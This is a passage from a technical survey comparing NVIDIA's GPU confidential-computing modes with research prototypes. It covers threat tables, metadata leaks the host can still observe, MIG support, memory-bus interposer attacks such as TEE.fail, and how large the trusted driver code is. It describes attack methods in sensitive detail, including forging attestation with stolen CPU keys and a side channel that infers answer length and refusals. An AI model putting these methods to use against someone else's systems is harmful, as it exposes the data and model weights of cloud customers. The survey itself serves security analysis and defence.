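Arm's specification included RME Device Attach when Sridhara and colleagues built ACAI, but even the simulator's SMMU did not support it. They worked around this with a second granule table for devices, much as CAGE had done for a different reason. Their results are evidence that the design can work, but they don't show how fast it would run on an Arm server.

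NVIDIA was shipping Blackwell's confidential mode, and its white paper describes both bounce buffers and direct access through TDISP. Evidence for direct access is harder to find. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests on an HGX B300 server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs and an Intel CPU with TDX. It still lists reduced bandwidth between CPU and GPU as a source of overhead. The host ran Linux 6.17 and the virtual machine ran 6.8, both older than the first standard version with TDISP support. The tests therefore probably used bounce buffers, unless NVIDIA had added its own patches.

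The test ran Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion weights, at seven levels of load. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, and by 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192 tokens. Only two of the fourteen combinations of load and prompt length reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises. The post also says that NVIDIA measured the time to the first token, which is how long a user waits before the answer begins, but the results table leaves it out.

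### Encrypted links between GPUs

A large model often needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results as they work. TDISP does not protect these exchanges when they travel over NVLink, because NVLink is NVIDIA's own connection and not part of PCIe. NVIDIA has changed its approach with each generation:

| System | GPUs protected together | Data on NVLink |
|---|---:|---|
| Hopper HGX in Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Not encrypted |
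| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance, but extended attestation to cover the switches. No other customer can send traffic through those switches while the job runs. But someone who tapped the NVLink connections inside the server could read intermediate results, an attack that Blackwell's NVLink encryption is meant to prevent.

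Blackwell also allows smaller groups of GPUs. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential computing services, lists protected configurations of one, two, four or eight GPUs, so a customer who needs more than one no longer has to take a whole server.

The B300 test gives some indication of how much this encryption slows a model down. At one byte per weight, Qwen 3.5's weights need about 397 GB, more than the 288 GB of memory on one B300, so the test must have split the model across several GPUs, presumably with NVLink encryption on. If so, the total throughput loss of 1.0% to 7.5% includes the overhead of encrypting those links, which NVIDIA does not report separately. A workload that exchanges more data between GPUs could lose more.

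Vera Rubin NVL72 succeeds Blackwell's rack-scale systems and has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. When NVL72 launched in January 2026, StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reported that its confidential mode would cover the whole rack and encrypt data on every bus. NVIDIA later said that manufacturers were producing and shipping the systems.

In this design, the CPU and GPU communicate over NVLink-C2C, a direct link between chips. PCIe's encryption does not cover this link, so NVIDIA has to provide its own. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" across the rack. This is a product claim, and it is much harder to achieve than the B300 result because 72 GPUs running one model can exchange far more data.

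Existing Grace Blackwell racks, which pair Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace CPUs, are getting a different kind of protection, a mode called Confidential Bare Metal. Super Protocol reports that support for it was announced on 21 October 2026. The mode does not use a confidential virtual machine, so customers have to build and secure the host operating system and all the software above it themselves.

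## Threat by threat: prototypes and products compared

The table below shows how far NVIDIA's products cover the threats the prototypes dealt with. "Newer products" means Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs and servers that support TDISP. "Addressed" means the product has a mechanism against the threat, "partly addressed" means some of the threat remains, and "excluded" means NVIDIA leaves the threat out of its threat model.

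| Threat | Prototype | Its remedy | Hopper | Newer products | Sources on the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile driver rewrites the GPU's page tables | Graviton | The GPU checks who owns each page | Addressed: the driver runs in the customer's virtual machine | Addressed: same method | Gu and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
| The host reaches the GPU over MMIO | HIX | The CPU admits only the GPU enclave | Partly addressed: a firewall hides GPU memory and nearly all registers | Partly addressed: TDISP adds a check, but few servers support it | Gu and colleagues; *CVM-Store* |
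| The host redirects or alters DMA | Graviton, HIX | Authenticated encryption | Addressed for bulk data | Addressed for bulk data: same method, or PCIe link encryption | Gu and colleagues |
| The host reroutes PCIe packets | HIX | The root complex locks the routes | Addressed: the packets hold ciphertext, and an imitation GPU fails attestation | Addressed: TDISP also locks the device's configuration | Gu and colleagues |
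| The next user finds leftover data | Graviton, HETEE | Wiping before reuse | Addressed: a security processor wipes memory | Addressed: same method | Gu and colleagues |
| The host controls scheduling, or tenants share a GPU | CRONUS | An isolated software stack for each device | Partly addressed: one customer per GPU; denial of service excluded | Partly addressed: same limits | Gu and colleagues; NVIDIA |
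| The host times the work | Telekine | Messages of fixed size at a fixed rate | Partly addressed: contents hidden, some activity visible | Partly addressed: same transfer method | Gu and colleagues |
| Someone has physical access | Graviton | Encryption outside the GPU package | Partly addressed: PCIe encrypted, NVLink not; opening the package excluded | Partly addressed: NVLink encrypted too | Gu and colleagues; Super Protocol |

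Hopper's protection against leftover data has one small gap. SEC2, the processor that wipes the GPU's memory, can't encrypt, so the host could tamper with the unprotected signal it sends when it finishes. But one customer has the whole GPU, so freed pages normally go back to the same customer, and SEC2 wipes the memory before anyone else can see it. A false signal therefore shouldn't expose data to another customer.

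### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between a confidential virtual machine and an H100. They found that several details about the traffic remained exposed in the memory the virtual machine shares with the host.

The driver manages the GPU by sending calls to firmware on the card. Encryption covers each command and its reply, but not the call metadata in the headers of the queues that carry them, so the host can follow a call's progress. Gu and colleagues also think a host could reorder, repeat or drop calls by altering the queue positions, which would partly undermine the integrity of the work as well as its secrecy.

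The duration of some calls also depends on how much data they move. The researchers recorded 4,394 small memory transfers between the driver and the firmware. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took similar amounts of time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took much longer, so an observer might be able to tell large ones from small ones. These are the driver's own management transfers. Separate copy engines carry a user's matrices.

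The channel to SEC2 exposes queue state and completion signals to the host, which could also change them. SEC2 would still reject a forged command because the driver signs each one. The copy engines encrypt their completion signals. For memory faults, the host sees only that the GPU has recorded a new one. Gu and colleagues consider this a low risk because faults are rare.

NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed source, so they could not determine how much of this applies to kernel launches, the events that Telekine's image attack relied on.

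In its release notes for Hopper, NVIDIA promises to encrypt and sign data and code and to provide "complete isolation from prying eyes". In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that Hopper's confidential computing mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security response team and recommended encrypting the queue details. Against the timing leak, they suggest making every call take the same time or adding random noise. Telekine's designers had already rejected random delays, so constant timing looks like the better option.

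### Hopper against Telekine's requirements

Hunt and colleagues set five requirements for a GPU that hides timing. Hopper clearly meets only some of them:

| Requirement | Hopper | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceal when each kernel finishes | Unproven | Gu and colleagues found encrypted signals from the copy engines and exposed ones from SEC2, and could not check kernel launches |
| Accept launches that do nothing | Possible, but not automatic | A program can launch empty kernels, but Gu and colleagues describe no built-in dummy traffic |
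| Take commands at a steady rate | Unknown | Gu and colleagues found some queues in protected memory, where the host can't watch them fill |
| Withhold performance counters | Apparently met | Yang and colleagues had to switch the GPU to a developer mode to read them |
| Prevent leaks between tenants | Met on the GPU itself | Yang and colleagues report that one virtual machine occupies the whole GPU |

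Encrypting a completion signal may not meet the first requirement. The signal arrives in memory that the host can read, so the host could presumably see when it changes, even without decrypting it. Telekine avoided this by copying data on a fixed schedule.

Telekine also required unified memory to be off, to hide page movements. Hopper supports unified memory and encrypts the pages, but each transfer still passes through shared memory. Users worried about revealing page movements can avoid unified memory.

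Language models could be good targets for timing attacks because they generate one token at a time in a regular sequence of steps. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a 2026 survey, notes that researchers have not systematically studied the side channels of language models inside TEEs. The gaps it lists include attention patterns, the key-value cache and speculative decoding, a method of generating several tokens at once.

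The closest measurements come from the cross-GPU attack by Song and colleagues. Across five models, their estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. They could also tell whether a model had refused a request, but only if its refusals were consistently shorter than its other answers. Balanced accuracy for detecting refusals reached at most 0.955, where guessing would score 0.5.

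The attack also needs a model that keeps sending data to host memory, and it failed on about a third of fresh victim processes. A production serving system with short bursts of traffic leaked too little to detect.

The researchers crossed the boundaries between processes, containers and Unix users, which are weaker than the boundary of a confidential virtual machine. The attacker's GPU kernel also has to read host memory directly. Hopper's confidential mode blocks such reads once a compute engine has used protected memory, so the attack probably wouldn't work unchanged from a second confidential GPU.

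A hostile hypervisor may not need a second GPU, since it can run timing programs on the CPU. Placing tenants on separate memory controllers almost removed the timing signal, but in a cloud the provider controls that placement.

### Confidential mode on partitioned GPUs

CRONUS lets tenants who distrust one another share a GPU. NVIDIA's closest equivalent is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a GPU into up to seven instances. NVIDIA has made conflicting statements about using MIG in confidential mode.

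NVIDIA claims on its product page for MIG that Hopper and Blackwell isolate each instance with confidential computing. But when a user on NVIDIA's developer forum could not get the two to work together, a reply in the thread *MIG + Confidential Computing* said that "MIG + CC is not currently supported". The user then quoted an NVIDIA document on the H100 that described several virtual machines sharing one GPU with both features in use.

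In *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, another forum user pointed out that NVIDIA's first white paper included several confidential tenants on one GPU, but the newer one no longer seemed to. A reply suggested that the hardware might support it even though the official document did not include it.

NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 list four supported modes, none of which divides a GPU. Three give a virtual machine one whole GPU, on Hopper, Blackwell or the RTX PRO 6000. The fourth is Hopper's Protected PCIe mode for eight GPUs. The release notes are better evidence than a product page or a forum reply because they list what the software supports.

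NVIDIA also filed a patent application, published in 2023, on confidential computing with partitioned processors. Most likely, NVIDIA designed the hardware with partitions in mind but had not enabled them in software by driver 580.

Later software added further restrictions. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers under Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, require every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode. A customer who needs several GPUs must take all the GPUs on the server in one virtual machine. Super Protocol lists smaller groups for Blackwell, so this second limit may come from the Kubernetes software rather than the GPUs.

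Several programs can still share a GPU inside one confidential virtual machine. In its early Hopper notes, NVIDIA allowed up to 18 CUDA contexts at a time because the copy engines have a limited number of secure channels. But these programs all trust the same guest operating system and driver, so the arrangement suits a single company running its own jobs but not tenants who distrust one another.

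Splitting a GPU between customers would waste less capacity on small jobs, but it might bring back some of the shared-hardware attacks that giving each customer a whole GPU prevents. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found isolation problems in MIG by analysing the GPU's address-translation caches.

### Memory-bus attacks and the CPU's attestation

Graviton's designers trusted memory inside the GPU package but not the bus between the CPU and its memory. Three attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, support that distrust. All three use an interposer, a small device that an attacker places between a memory module and its slot.

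WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek, but TEE.fail works on DDR5. It therefore affects Intel's TDX and the latest form of AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies that NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes and requires the attacker to compromise the operating system kernel. A dishonest cloud provider already controls the host's kernel, so this requirement would not stop it.

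*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same weakness. Server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key. If a memory location switches between two values, someone watching the bus sees two ciphertexts alternate and, after working out which is which, can read every later change. Battering RAM instead makes several addresses lead to the same physical memory.

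Earlier SGX chips for consumer computers resisted these attacks because their encryption also changed with every write. The CPU had to store extra data to do this, and SGX could protect only a limited region of memory. Yang and colleagues explain that Intel's newer method doesn't need this data and can cover all of a server's memory.

Graviton's assumption that on-package memory can be trusted still looks sound for the H100. The H100's memory has no slot for an interposer, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package would probably destroy the chip. Yang and colleagues also knew of no real-world Rowhammer attack on this kind of stacked memory. The RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its external memory, and given the attacks on CPUs, it is important to know whether the ciphertext changes with every write, even when the data is the same.

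The package also doesn't block electromagnetic signals, which can reveal what a chip is doing. Wang and Oswald warn that GPUs tend to emit more observable signals than CPUs because they use more power. Telekine's designers excluded physical side channels of this kind from their threat model.

#### How a broken CPU affects a sound GPU

TEE.fail extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). With such a key, an attacker can make ordinary software look like a genuine confidential virtual machine. The researchers say they could also use the keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI workloads without TEE protection.

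The GPU's key doesn't prevent this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote user checks two reports, one from the CPU about the virtual machine and one from the GPU. Gu and colleagues traced a process in which software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU, but they describe no step in which the GPU checks the virtual machine. If an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the user can't determine from a genuine GPU report who controls the software using the GPU. The user may then send private data or model weights to a machine that the attacker can read.

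Some prototypes could avoid this dependence on the CPU. Graviton's runtime could run on the user's own premises, and Telekine's client always did. ITX let data owners send their keys directly to the accelerator's security chip. Here, a stolen CPU key should not reveal the data, because no cloud CPU holds the secrets. NVIDIA's design depends on the CPU so that existing applications can run unchanged in the cloud. TDISP still depends on the CPU, whose security manager authenticates the device.

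*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan processors without physical access. The published attack covers only Milan, and Gu and colleagues' H100 server had a newer AMD processor.

#### What the CPU makers replied

Intel (2025) confirmed that the TEE.fail research covered its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but said such physical attacks remained out of scope. AMD also considers them out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. The affected processors include the fifth-generation Xeons that Yang and colleagues used with their H100, and the Xeon 6 chosen for NVIDIA's DGX Rubin NVL8.

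*TEE Anchor* explains that a proper fix would require new encryption hardware inside the CPU, and says waiting for one is unrealistic. It proposes that organisations also vouch for TEEs. This could help a customer who trusts the organisation running the data centre, but confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

The CPU and GPU threat models don't match. NVIDIA's mode is meant to withstand someone who taps the PCIe link, but Intel and AMD exclude tapping the memory bus in the same server from their threat models. A customer who uses the CPU and GPU together gets only the protection that they have in common.

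### The driver inside the trusted boundary

Where the GPU driver runs determines what an attacker could gain by taking it over:

| Design | Where the driver runs | What the attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Graviton, StrongBox, CAGE, GEVisor | The untrusted operating system | Timing and availability, but not protected data |
| Honeycomb | A separate virtual machine under a monitor | The same, as long as the monitor works |
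| CRONUS | An isolated partition for each device | Presumably the data of every tenant on that device |
| HIX | One enclave shared by all users | The keys and data of every user |
| Hopper and Blackwell | Each customer's own virtual machine | That customer's data |

NVIDIA's customers have to trust far more code than users of most of the prototypes.

Partial counts of the trusted code in CRONUS and Honeycomb were about 71,700 and 82,000 lines. The open-source part of NVIDIA's kernel driver alone has 1.4 million lines, and the customer must also trust a guest operating system, CUDA and the GPU's firmware.

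ACAI, which also runs the full driver in a confidential virtual machine, gives a better idea of the total, at about 26 million lines.

These counts cover different parts of each system and are only a rough guide to security. Much of a Linux kernel supports hardware that a confidential virtual machine never uses. Security also depends on how easily an attacker can send harmful input to the trusted code.

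NVIDIA's driver now reads queue headers from memory that the host can change, so a mistake in handling them could let the host attack the driver inside the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate such an attack, but they found that much of the GPU software predates confidential computing and doesn't meet its stricter requirements, so developers must update each part individually.

The virtual machine fully controls the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can undermine the GPU's protection too. Gu and colleagues cite eight publications on security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on Intel's TDX. In two of the attacks on AMD's technology, the hypervisor sends malicious interrupts to the protected virtual machine. Vendors can fix many such flaws with firmware or microcode updates, but customers then have to check that their provider has installed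 them.

Keeping the driver outside the TCB also has drawbacks. Graviton, for example, loses memory compaction, and an untrusted driver can time every task. Under NVIDIA's design, the host has to infer task activity from the traffic it can still see.

NVIDIA could shrink the trusted code by removing parts of the driver that a confidential virtual machine doesn't need, as CRONUS did with its own driver. A smaller driver would still have to handle the unprotected queue headers safely, and customers would still have to trust NVIDIA's closed firmware.
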